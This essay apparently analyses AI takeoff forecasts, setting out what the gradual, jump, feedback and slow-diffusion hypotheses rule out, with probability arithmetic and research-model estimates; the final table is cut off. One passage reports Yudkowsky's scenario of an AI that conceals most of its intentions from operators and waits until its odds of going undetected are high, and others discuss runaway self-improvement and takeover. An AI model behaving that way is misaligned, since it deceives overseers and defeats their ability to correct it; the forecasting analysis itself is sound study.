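Suppose a caretaker predicts that the lift in his building will squeak for weeks before it breaks down. His prediction rules out a breakdown with no squeaks before it. It allows squeaks that lead to nothing, since he made no claim about those. It also leaves open how many weeks the squeaking lasts and how loud it is, and if any faint noise can count as a squeak, he will hardly ever be wrong. If an identical lift next door broke down in silence, that would be evidence against his prediction.

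Yudkowsky pressed Christiano for signs that would count against his view. Most of what Christiano's view strictly ruled out concerned events so late in AI takeoff that nobody would learn much from them in time.

### A forecast spread over everything

Suppose one of five outcomes, A to E, will happen next year. The first hypothesis assigns 80% to A and 5% to each of the others, while the second assigns 20% to each of the five. If A happens, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. If any other outcome happens, the ratio is 20/5, or 4 to 1 in favour of the second.

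No outcome can refute the rival hypothesis, because it assigns each one a fair chance, but it gains support only when the outcome favoured by the narrow hypothesis fails to occur. If the years are similar and independent, and the favoured outcome occurs in k out of n of them, the combined likelihood ratio is 4^(2k − n) to 1 in favour of the narrow hypothesis. Four hits in five years make it 64 to 1. The ratio is even if the favoured outcome occurs in half the years, well below the 80% that the narrow hypothesis predicts.

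The open hypothesis also never assigns the highest probability to what happens in any one year. If B happens, the open hypothesis assigned it a higher probability than the hypothesis that favoured A did, but only a quarter of the probability assigned by any hypothesis that put 80% on B.

Putting 20% on everything is still a forecast, but some hypotheses give none for the quantity in question. Christiano faced this problem when he tried to score the fast-takeoff view on AI revenue. He assumed that, on that view, yearly revenue from large general AI systems would stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before explosive growth began, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion in 2023. That would rule out two of the six, so the fast view would have given revenue that high a probability of 4/6, and the likelihood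 ratio in favour of a slow takeoff would be 1.5. At $100 billion, the ratio would be 3.

A commenter who expected a fast takeoff replied that this wasn't his forecast. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. It would be a mistake to treat the law as assigning probability to every possible half-life and then penalize it for vagueness. A physicist who accepts the law uses other knowledge to predict the half-life. Likewise, the commenter would forecast revenue by looking at products and markets, as anyone else would. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so he thought anyone could safely have guessed $1 billion.

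Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does limit what earlier AI can do, because it implies that earlier AI will not transform the world first, so there must be some ceiling on its revenue. He accepted that people might revise their beliefs only as revenue went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, if that was where the commenter put the ceiling, but he asked what principle made the first figure possible and the second impossible. The commenter seems right about $1 billion, where both sides would have used the same market data and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Christiano is right that revenue must start to count against the view at some figure, and whoever holds the view should name that figure before revenue reaches it.

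### The output-doubling test

In 2018, Christiano proposed the best-known test of the gradual hypothesis, under which world output must complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against the 3–4% that was normal when he and Yudkowsky discussed the test. The four-year period must end before the one-year period starts because the test would otherwise be trivial. Output doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling, unless it shrinks over the other three. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

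History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Both rest on crude estimates of prehistoric economies, but they fall around the spread of farming, one of the few changes that people compare with general AI. That makes them more worrying than two exceptions would otherwise be.

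The hypothesis rules out failing the test, but Christiano wasn't certain of the hypothesis, so he gave failure a probability of about 30%. The combined estimate of 221 people on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was a 57% chance of passing.

A gradual improvement in AI can still fail the test. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, Christiano considered a world in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI produces about as much as people do. Total output more than doubles over the previous four years, growing by 119%, so this case passes. If AI output grows fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling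 begins when AI produces only a third as much as people, and total output has grown by 49% over the previous four years. With tenfold growth, the figure is 26%. The last two cases fail the test, although AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both.

Christiano put the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year. He later raised his probability that takeoff would fail his test to between 40% and 50%, with most of the failures close to the boundary. The test therefore mainly measures the speed of takeoff rather than its continuity. A takeoff that includes a jump can also pass. If ordinary AI products doubled world output over four years and a wholly new design then took over in a week, the takeoff would meet the wording of Christiano's test even though Yudkowsky had been right about the danger.

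### Earlier systems that could do nearly the same

Christiano's other claim, which is closer to what safety planners need, is that earlier systems could have done practically the same thing as the decisive system. He suggested asking how long each AI would take to improve itself to far beyond human level without human help. This time would fall as AI got better, and his natural guess was that it would halve about once a year.

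Suppose the time a system needs to run away halves every year, and the first system able to do it would need ten years. A system built one year later would need five years and finish at year 6. One built at year 2 would need two and a half years and finish at year 4.5. One built at year 3 would need fifteen months and finish at year 4.25, before any of the others, since one built at year 4 would need seven and a half months and finish at about year 4.6. In general, the first system to finish takes about 1.44 times the halving period. With a halving period of one year, nobody would see an AI run away in a day, because a slower one would already have done so. For the first takeoff to last one day, the time needed would have to halve about every 17 hours.

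The calculation assumes that someone starts the slow systems and leaves them running. Christiano conceded that nobody was building a self-improving AI at the time, because it would be too slow to be useful, and that the first real one would probably skip some of the curve.

Cotra put the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would take to run away. For weak systems the time is infinite, since they never would. As systems get stronger, Christiano expects the time to drop from infinity to a large number and keep falling, while Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a fairly small number. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to run away in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but he didn't agree that it would come more than two years before.

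If Christiano is right, the decisive system has to be a plain and obvious example of technology that was already earning trillions of dollars. He agreed to this when Yudkowsky asked, subject to a more precise definition of "plain and obvious". It follows, as Yudkowsky pointed out, that nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this ruled out what Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that someone could find out but that few people yet know, and he thought much of the history of technology consists of them.

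### What the gradual hypothesis leaves open

The test contains no date, so its wording would have allowed the four-year doubling to begin in 2025. Yudkowsky asked whether anything would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said he would have been wrong if that meant a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, but not if it only meant that things felt crazy. Christiano's wider picture limits the date loosely because it includes trillions of dollars of investment. In 2021 he put yearly spending on AI research at around $10 billion, which would have to double between six and seven times to reach $1 trillion. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

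It is also unclear which measure has to be smooth. In the same conversation, Christiano offered the compute needed for a fixed result, the quality of results for a fixed budget, revenue, and Elo ratings for games. AlphaGo showed that two such measures can describe the same program very differently, so someone defending the hypothesis can usually find a smooth measure if they can choose it afterwards. Christiano committed himself most firmly on the relation between model size and performance, saying that any big break there would be significant evidence against his view.

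A third uncertainty is what counts as "AI". Christiano predicted that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped lay out a chip would count if the new chip let researchers write in one month a paper that used to take two. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky then asked about journal editors, who might not speed up at all. Christiano replied that he meant total progress with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept the rate of progress from ever doubling. His answer is clear, but testing the prediction would require measuring the speed of a whole field, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could do.

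Finally, the hypothesis leaves open whether the decisive system lies in the heavily funded centre, because someone who holds it can still change what counts as part of the crowded field after a surprise.

Yudkowsky's general complaint was that the premises of Christiano's forecast could come true in many ways without its conclusion coming true. He gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. Such an AI may well exist before one that can hide everything, though perhaps only two hours before. It will do nothing alarming, because it expects the operators to catch it. If it regarded being caught as 99 times as bad as success was good, it would act only once its chance of success passed 99%. Raising that chance from 98% to 99.5% would then change its behaviour completely, without any abrupt change in its abilities.

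Christiano replied that he had no strong view about predecessors with 90% of the technology, only about predecessors that could do practically the same thing. This covers cases where a missing ingredient makes an otherwise similar system useless, but not the concealment case, where the earlier system has nearly the same ability and does not use it. In that case, a developer would get some warning from measuring how well its systems could hide things, but none from waiting for a minor incident. The claim also forbids very little until someone specifies how much earlier the predecessor must appear. Christiano's answer was years, which makes the claim forbid a great deal.

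The signs that would have worried Christiano are easier to recognise. One was a clever idea that improved performance more than quadrupling spending on compute would, which he did not expect in crowded fields within a few years. Another was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. He also named AI that was not worth much money even though it passed a competently run Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person. If AI as a whole grew slowly, he would count that as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it.

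### What the jump hypothesis forbids

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He was happy to argue that output would not double within four years before then, and he called the point "massively overdetermined". He also said that trillions of dollars of investment and revenue in AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited".

His reasons concerned institutions more than intelligence. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change very little. He also argued that better AI would not remove the legal barriers to building houses, and that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless in existing cities, although a new city built around such cars could profit from them. Christiano and Cotra answered that chips, factories, solar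 panels and shipping face fewer such obstacles, and that early growth would come from those industries.

The prediction that there won't be large economic growth before general AI therefore depends on two assumptions: that institutions will reject most of what AI offers, and that general AI will arrive before they change. Neither is part of the claim that some insight or threshold suddenly produces general intelligence. Yudkowsky sketched an exception in which an AI persuades voters on Twitter to accept open borders and more housing, output doubles over four years, and general AI still arrives and kills everyone. Large growth would be evidence against his view of the economy, but little evidence against the jump hypothesis's central claim.

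Yudkowsky complained about the assumptions behind the doubling test, and Bensinger expanded the complaint into a list, which Yudkowsky endorsed. It has about half a dozen conditions, from research decisions to regulation, that must all hold before superintelligence arrives for the test to pass. If there were six independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of holding, the test would have about a 12% chance of passing. The conditions surely aren't independent, since a technology profitable enough to attract builders would also attract users and lobbyists, so with the same 70% chances the figure would be higher.

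The jump hypothesis leaves almost everything else open. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's program for writing computer code, stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. The jump can also be of any size or length. According to Cotra, he had said that the passage from below human level to above it could take two hours or a couple of years, depending on how it came about. There can also be any number of precursors. Yudkowsky said that whatever happens, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one.

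Yudkowsky's technical prediction about how general AI will arrive looks more restrictive. He did not expect it to come from making existing models larger, and thought it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Christiano tried to make this precise by describing possible changes to the design of language models and asking which were big. Yudkowsky called several of them big or borderline, including some similar to changes researchers had already made. Christiano observed that, by this standard, big changes were already happening more than once a year. If so, general AI is almost certain to follow a big change, and the prediction can hardly fail. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a big change but not one that yields a big improvement, so the question is again how large the gain is.

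This openness led to Christiano's main complaint. He saw the jump view as "who knows, could be anything", followed by something extreme at the end. He didn't mind a hypothesis that agreed with his about every event before then, but he objected to Yudkowsky claiming credit for those events. Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 surprised people with gradualist views, and Christiano argued that such a claim requires a prediction made in advance.

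He is right about credit. If the jump hypothesis gave AlphaGo's victory no higher probability than its rival did, the victory is no evidence for it. That doesn't make the hypothesis false. A prediction that a bridge will one day collapse can be true without describing how traffic will flow until then. But if the hypothesis gave real probability to an early jump, each year without one lowers its probability somewhat, and it can't regain the lost support without bold predictions.

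Yudkowsky named some observations that would count against his own view. If spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, an observer should weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He thought spending near $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. For someone who gave the gradual hypothesis 20%, a ratio of 20 would raise that to 83%. He would also have conceded a good deal if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year, or if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and raw materials. World economic growth of 10% a year that clearly came from AI would look to him like the start of what Christiano forecast, though his own model did not forbid it.

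### The trouble with finding a bet

Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, which would have required both men to put numbers on their views, but they had great difficulty agreeing on a bet. For the near term, both relied on the methods of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, who mostly extend existing trends with small adjustments. When two people extend the same trend, they give the outcome the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens.

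Yudkowsky predicted that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano liked the idea and suggested timing AI's progress from the level of an average high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky then imagined that someone would collect the past data and find that the times were indeed shrinking. Christiano would predict that they would keep shrinking at the same rate, and Yudkowsky would object that this was his trend and that Christiano should predict a constant time. Each thought the world already looked the way his own theory described, so each felt entitled to claim existing trends as predictions of that theory.

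Cotra proposed betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. This suits Yudkowsky's position, because he could not have named Go in 2015 as the next trend to break, but he could say that such breaks happen more often than Christiano expects. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would both look up how often trends had broken before and arrive at the same number again. He also distrusted benchmarks, because developers train their systems to do well on them, and scores can keep rising smoothly while becoming a worse measure of real ability.

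Payment was another obstacle to betting, because the jump hypothesis makes its boldest predictions about the final stage, when there may be no one alive to collect. In a bet on whether world growth would reach 10%, Christiano could win as soon as it did, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. A bet on income from Codex could mislead in either direction, since competition might hold earnings down while the program became far more useful.

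Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest with two concrete cases. One was an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before sustained 7% yearly growth in world output, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give more than 90%. Yudkowsky explained that any high figure from him would come mostly from his doubts about growth. He gave a 40% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the end came within five years, and 65% if it came later. Christiano soon added that the proof coming first wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth fairly late. Even if Yudkowsky's figure were the 90% Christiano attributed to him, a proof before such growth would favour the jump hypothesis by only 2.7 to 1.

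The other case was an imaginary 2023 headline about DeepMind releasing a translation program that matched the best earlier system with a twelfth of the training compute. Christiano agreed that a tenfold advantage over Google's own researchers in the following year would be "a significant strike" against him. But filling in the details raised more questions. The comparison might use a year-old rival system, DeepMind might never publish its compute, or the gain might appear only on long texts, which few people had tried to translate by machine. Yudkowsky was still encouraged, because they had at last described a world that clearly did not fit Christiano's view.

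They also discussed a less formal method, which would have avoided some of these problems. Each would say what he expected over the next three years, and any prediction the other endorsed would count for neither side. That rule removes predictions with a likelihood ratio near 1 before anyone knows the outcome, and a forecaster comparing the two hypotheses can apply it to the entries below.

| | Gradual hypothesis | Jump hypothesis |
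|---|---|---|
| Forbids | A one-year doubling of world output with no complete four-year doubling before it; a decisive system with no near-equal years earlier | An AI-driven four-year doubling of world output before the decisive system |
| Merely permits | A very fast finish; large surprises in small or neglected fields | Smooth benchmarks, rising revenue, stagnation, or sudden leaps in single products |
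| Free parameters | Date; which measure must be smooth; what counts as AI; how close to the funded centre the decisive system lies | Date; size and length of the jump; what counts as a precursor or a big insight |
| Bad signs for its holder | A break in the relation between model size and performance; one idea worth more than four times the compute in a crowded field; very able AI that earns little | More than $50 billion spent on one AI project, and far more so $10 trillion; factories that copy themselves; 10% world growth from AI |

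## Stating what the feedback and slow-diffusion hypotheses forbid and leave open

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what will come before the decisive system. The feedback hypothesis is about what happens once AI does much of the work of AI research, and it is compatible with both their accounts of how AI gets that far. It predicts a smooth rise that could take months or centuries. The slow-diffusion hypothesis is that outside the laboratory, firms, courts and power companies have to change before AI can change economic output. This limits the pace of economic change but puts almost no limit on what AI can do in a test.

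### How much a doubling of research buys

The feedback loop starts when AI systems do part of the work of improving AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers find further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each new one takes more effort than the last.

The returns parameter, r, shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software quality means how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do, and cumulative research input means all the research effort to date. If software is four times better after 2,000 researcher-years than it was after 1,000, its quality has doubled twice, so r is 2.

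Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so research per year rises in proportion to software quality. Doubling the quality requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. When r is 1, b is also 1 and quality grows exponentially. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. (In the earlier growth law, dA/dt = c·A^p, the exponent p is 2 − 1/r.) If the first doubling takes four months, the totals are:

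| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) | Thirty doublings (about a billion times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years | 7,100 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 years | 317 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 13 months | 14 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 11 months | 11 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the wait for a billionfold gain from three centuries to three years. As with the earlier growth laws, early data would barely distinguish these two cases, because their second doublings finish only about five weeks apart. The waits in the last column range from 11 months to 7,100 years, even though no row contains a jump.

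The threshold at r = 1 applies only while compute is fixed. If compute grows exponentially as developers buy more chips, and r is below 1, software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. If r is 0.8 and compute doubles every year, software would approach four doublings a year. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone but allows very fast progress while compute keeps growing.

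### What the forecasting models assume

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model simulated the loop within the whole AI industry. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model estimates the compute needed to train general AI by comparison with the human brain. It then splits AI software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises. The model calculates software progress from the automated tasks and the compute for experiments, and better software raises effective compute again.

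The speed of takeoff in this model depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, crossing it takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold each year and 2.7 years when it grows thirtyfold. Davidson's original settings gave general AI in 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, has a similar structure. Both simulations continue past full automation, but according to the AI Futures Project, their creators don't claim to model that stage well.

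In 2025, Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, focused its research on that later stage. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: one in software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that also includes making the chips. Developers can copy new software in hours but need years to build a chip factory, so the software loop could be the quickest.

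Davidson and Houlden estimated the loop's speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put the initial speed-up from fully automated research at 2 to 32 times, and r at 0.4 to 3.6. If software would otherwise double every eight months, the first doubling takes four months at the low end of the speed-up and about a week at the high end. With r at 2, thirty doublings take 14 months at the low end and 26 days at the high end. If r is distributed log-uniformly over its range, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58%. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the loop compresses more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

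The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its estimates on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In its model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding matters less as compute for experiments runs short, so a very fast takeoff usually requires improvements in taste alone to make each doubling faster than the last.

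With the newer model's median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple law. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, or an r of about 2. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the newer model's runs, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model. The runs also include growth in compute, so takeoff can be fast even when taste alone wouldn't shorten the doublings. Outcomes range from reaching superintelligence a few months after full research automation to an explosion that dies out until more chips arrive.

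In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, raised the model's 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found very fast takeoffs less likely after simulating the training runs, since a developer has to train a new AI before it can use a better training method. The effect could be large, because in the r = 2 row of the table the twentieth doubling takes about four hours, and no developer could apply it that quickly if training still took weeks.

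The same update shows how much judgment goes into the inputs. Its three forecasters chose values of 2.3, 2.69 and 3 on the model's scale for the rate at which research taste improves. One of them, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for unknown delays by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his runs. To account for hardware automation, he capped the takeoff length in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped.

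*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest version as of November 2026, kept the existing model and discarded the runs that didn't match recent evidence. Even the modellers' most aggressive settings had given a probability of less than 4% to the research speed-up they now inferred. Discarding runs is a legitimate way to update, but the forecast then depends on a small part of the original distribution, where the modellers had the least reason to check their assumptions.

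A simpler model gives a similarly wide range for an earlier stage. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, assumes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% automation of AI research requires a further gain of 4.5 to 67 times (e^1.5 to e^4.2). At a constant fivefold a year, that takes 11 to 31 months.

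These models also differ on where the acceleration ends. Davidson and Houlden allow software efficiency to improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude before it reaches its limit. They base this on the human brain, which uses far less computation in a lifetime of learning than AI training does, and then allow for methods better than the brain's. In the AI Futures Project's model, ability levels off at the limits of intelligence, but the project says this usually slows the approach to superintelligence only slightly. The ceiling therefore affects the final size of the gain much more than it affects the first few years. For example, when r is 2, fifty doublings take at most a few days longer than twenty.

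### Whether thought can replace experiments

The calculation of r assumes that AI researchers can turn more thought into more progress without more chips. Several researchers at Epoch AI have questioned this, because testing ideas requires compute. If a laboratory had a million brilliant researchers but only one available computer, most of their ideas would be waiting to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a standard formula from economics. Research effort F depends on compute for research, K, and cognitive labour, L:

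F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ is the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each and γ is one half. If its labour grows and its compute doesn't, research speeds up as follows:

| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
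|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1.0 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

When σ is below 1, adding labour alone cannot produce an unlimited explosion in research, but the limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9, a laboratory could still do research hundreds of times faster.

In Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, φ reflects how existing software quality affects the difficulty of improving it, and λ reflects the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. When σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). When σ equals 1, the condition also depends on compute's share, γ, and becomes r(1 − γ) > 1, so r must exceed 2 if γ is one half. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires φ > 1, but then a constant number of human researchers would also eventually produce it, which Whitfill and Wu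 find implausible.

Historical estimates of r can therefore be too high for a scenario in which compute is held fixed. If staff and compute for experiments grew together and a forecaster credits all the progress to staff, she could measure an r of 1.4 in a field where the effective figure with fixed compute is 0.7, assuming γ is one half. Whitfill and Wu report that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch found that returns above the threshold were possible, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

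Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As wages rose relative to the price of compute, the laboratories shifted strongly towards compute, as would be expected if it can easily replace staff. This gave a σ of 2.58 across 27 yearly observations. But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also measured research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support, which gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

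Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute over time, so they applied one reported ratio, that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run is therefore constant in their data, which means it can't be used to estimate how laboratories substitute between experiments and staff. The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data, but if the first version of the regression had been right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed it. The study places σ only somewhere between the values in the top and bottom rows of the table.

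One reply to the bottleneck objection is that more thought can go into choosing experiments, so that fewer are wasted, and into small experiments that predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's scale is informative, the compute for one frontier-scale test can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, which requires AI to get better than people at extrapolating from small tests. Another reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that a project with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. Davidson has also objected that estimates of σ from ordinary industries describe modest changes over short periods, not a research process that AI has rebuilt around scarce chips.

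Compute is also only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour and data, either of which could weaken the link from more capable AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, getting more research out of each unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If every task is essential, the human share limits research as time spent waiting for experiments does, so research can speed up at most tenfold when the share is 10% and at most a hundredfold when it is 1%.

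Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will keep the self-improvement loop from accelerating, though it expects at least a year of rapid progress. Friction that wasted a quarter of the returns would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that thought can replace experiments and a 58% chance that r exceeds 1 should give a self-sustaining software explosion about a 29% chance, if she treats the two as independent.

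### What the loop rules out

The weakest version of the feedback hypothesis is that AI makes AI research faster. It forbids very little, since a one-off doubling of research speed followed by a long slowdown would be consistent with it. The stronger version, that software progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, forbids that slowdown until progress nears a ceiling. Unlike the jump hypothesis, it also forbids a leap in capability with no earlier rise in the pace of research.

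The most informative test would be a period in which a laboratory's compute stopped growing while its AI researchers kept improving. Faster software progress then would support the strong version, and slower progress would count against it. While compute and automation grow together, a fast year is only weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because enough new chips could also lead to a fast year in any of the rows with r below 1.

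### Fast laboratories and slow offices

The fullest statement of the slow-diffusion hypothesis is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply a small impact. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns methods into products, and adoption and diffusion, in which people start using the products and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They describe this as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

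The essay rejects fast takeoff, but its economic forecast is compatible with almost any path of laboratory capability. Scores could double on every benchmark, or not improve for three years, without contradicting the forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had led readers to their essay, because one update to one product is poor evidence about the trajectory of AI. By the same reasoning, one spectacular model wouldn't be strong evidence against their view.

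Adoption in the economy can also affect progress in the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which researchers keep learning from real-world use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption will eventually slow capability gains, especially in work that a computer can't check by itself.

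In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a condition: the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This protects the framework from the events most likely to refute it, since runaway self-improvement would end the period in which it applies without proving it wrong. He also made a bolder claim, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim would be false if a company automated all its research and most office workers lost their jobs within two years.

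Narayanan argues for it by saying that each step from capability to effect can fail. He separates delegating a task from automating it, automating tasks from automating a whole process, and automating a process from making faster progress. As a precedent, he cites software teams that still need engineers even though AI writes nearly all their code, and he sees only a moderate rise in how quickly they ship. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even once AI does every task that anyone can specify. However, the software case is about a year old, which is too short a time to tell whether the bottleneck is permanent or just a delay.

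"Work between the tasks" also needs to be defined in advance, or it can mean whatever people happen to be doing at the time. Narayanan does name one boundary, a closed loop in which AI builds its successor without people, and he thinks regulators should focus on it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the central claim in a testable form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026): human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities does.

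Testing the slow-diffusion hypothesis depends on how one measures adoption. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* report that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Adoption looks very fast when measured by users and slow when measured by hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes *AI as Normal Technology*'s measures of adoption. Hours are more relevant to the hypothesis, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but hasn't reorganised their work.

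Adoption that takes decades can still produce fast growth. Suppose AI spreads along an S-shaped curve and takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, all of the same size. If each firm that reorganises around AI doubles its output, the spread adds at most about 4 percentage points to yearly growth. If each produces ten times as much, the peak is about 12 points, and at a hundred times it is about 20, which briefly matches the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling. To rule out fast growth, the slow-diffusion hypothesis therefore has to limit the gain per firm as well as the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks may limit both.

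### The same forecast for opposite reasons

Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth. He told Christiano that regulation would keep AI from changing output much until a system arrived that killed everyone. For the years before that, he and Narayanan would make nearly the same forecast of world output, although Yudkowsky expects human extinction and Narayanan expects people to remain in control.

Ordinary growth figures therefore can't distinguish between them. Suppose a forecaster starts with 40% on the gradual hypothesis, 20% on the jump hypothesis and 40% on slow diffusion, treating them as exclusive. She gives five more years of ordinary growth probabilities of 40%, 90% and 95% under these hypotheses, respectively. If growth does stay ordinary, her probabilities become 22%, 25% and 53%. She now thinks a sudden catastrophe is more likely than she did before, because ordinary growth is evidence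 mainly against Christiano's gradual hypothesis.

The two explanations for slow growth lead to different predictions. Yudkowsky blames laws and officials, so AI should quickly raise output in a country that removed most of its barriers to building, medicine and transport. If adoption there still took decades because firms and workers changed slowly, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

| | Feedback hypothesis | Slow-diffusion hypothesis |
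|---|---|---|
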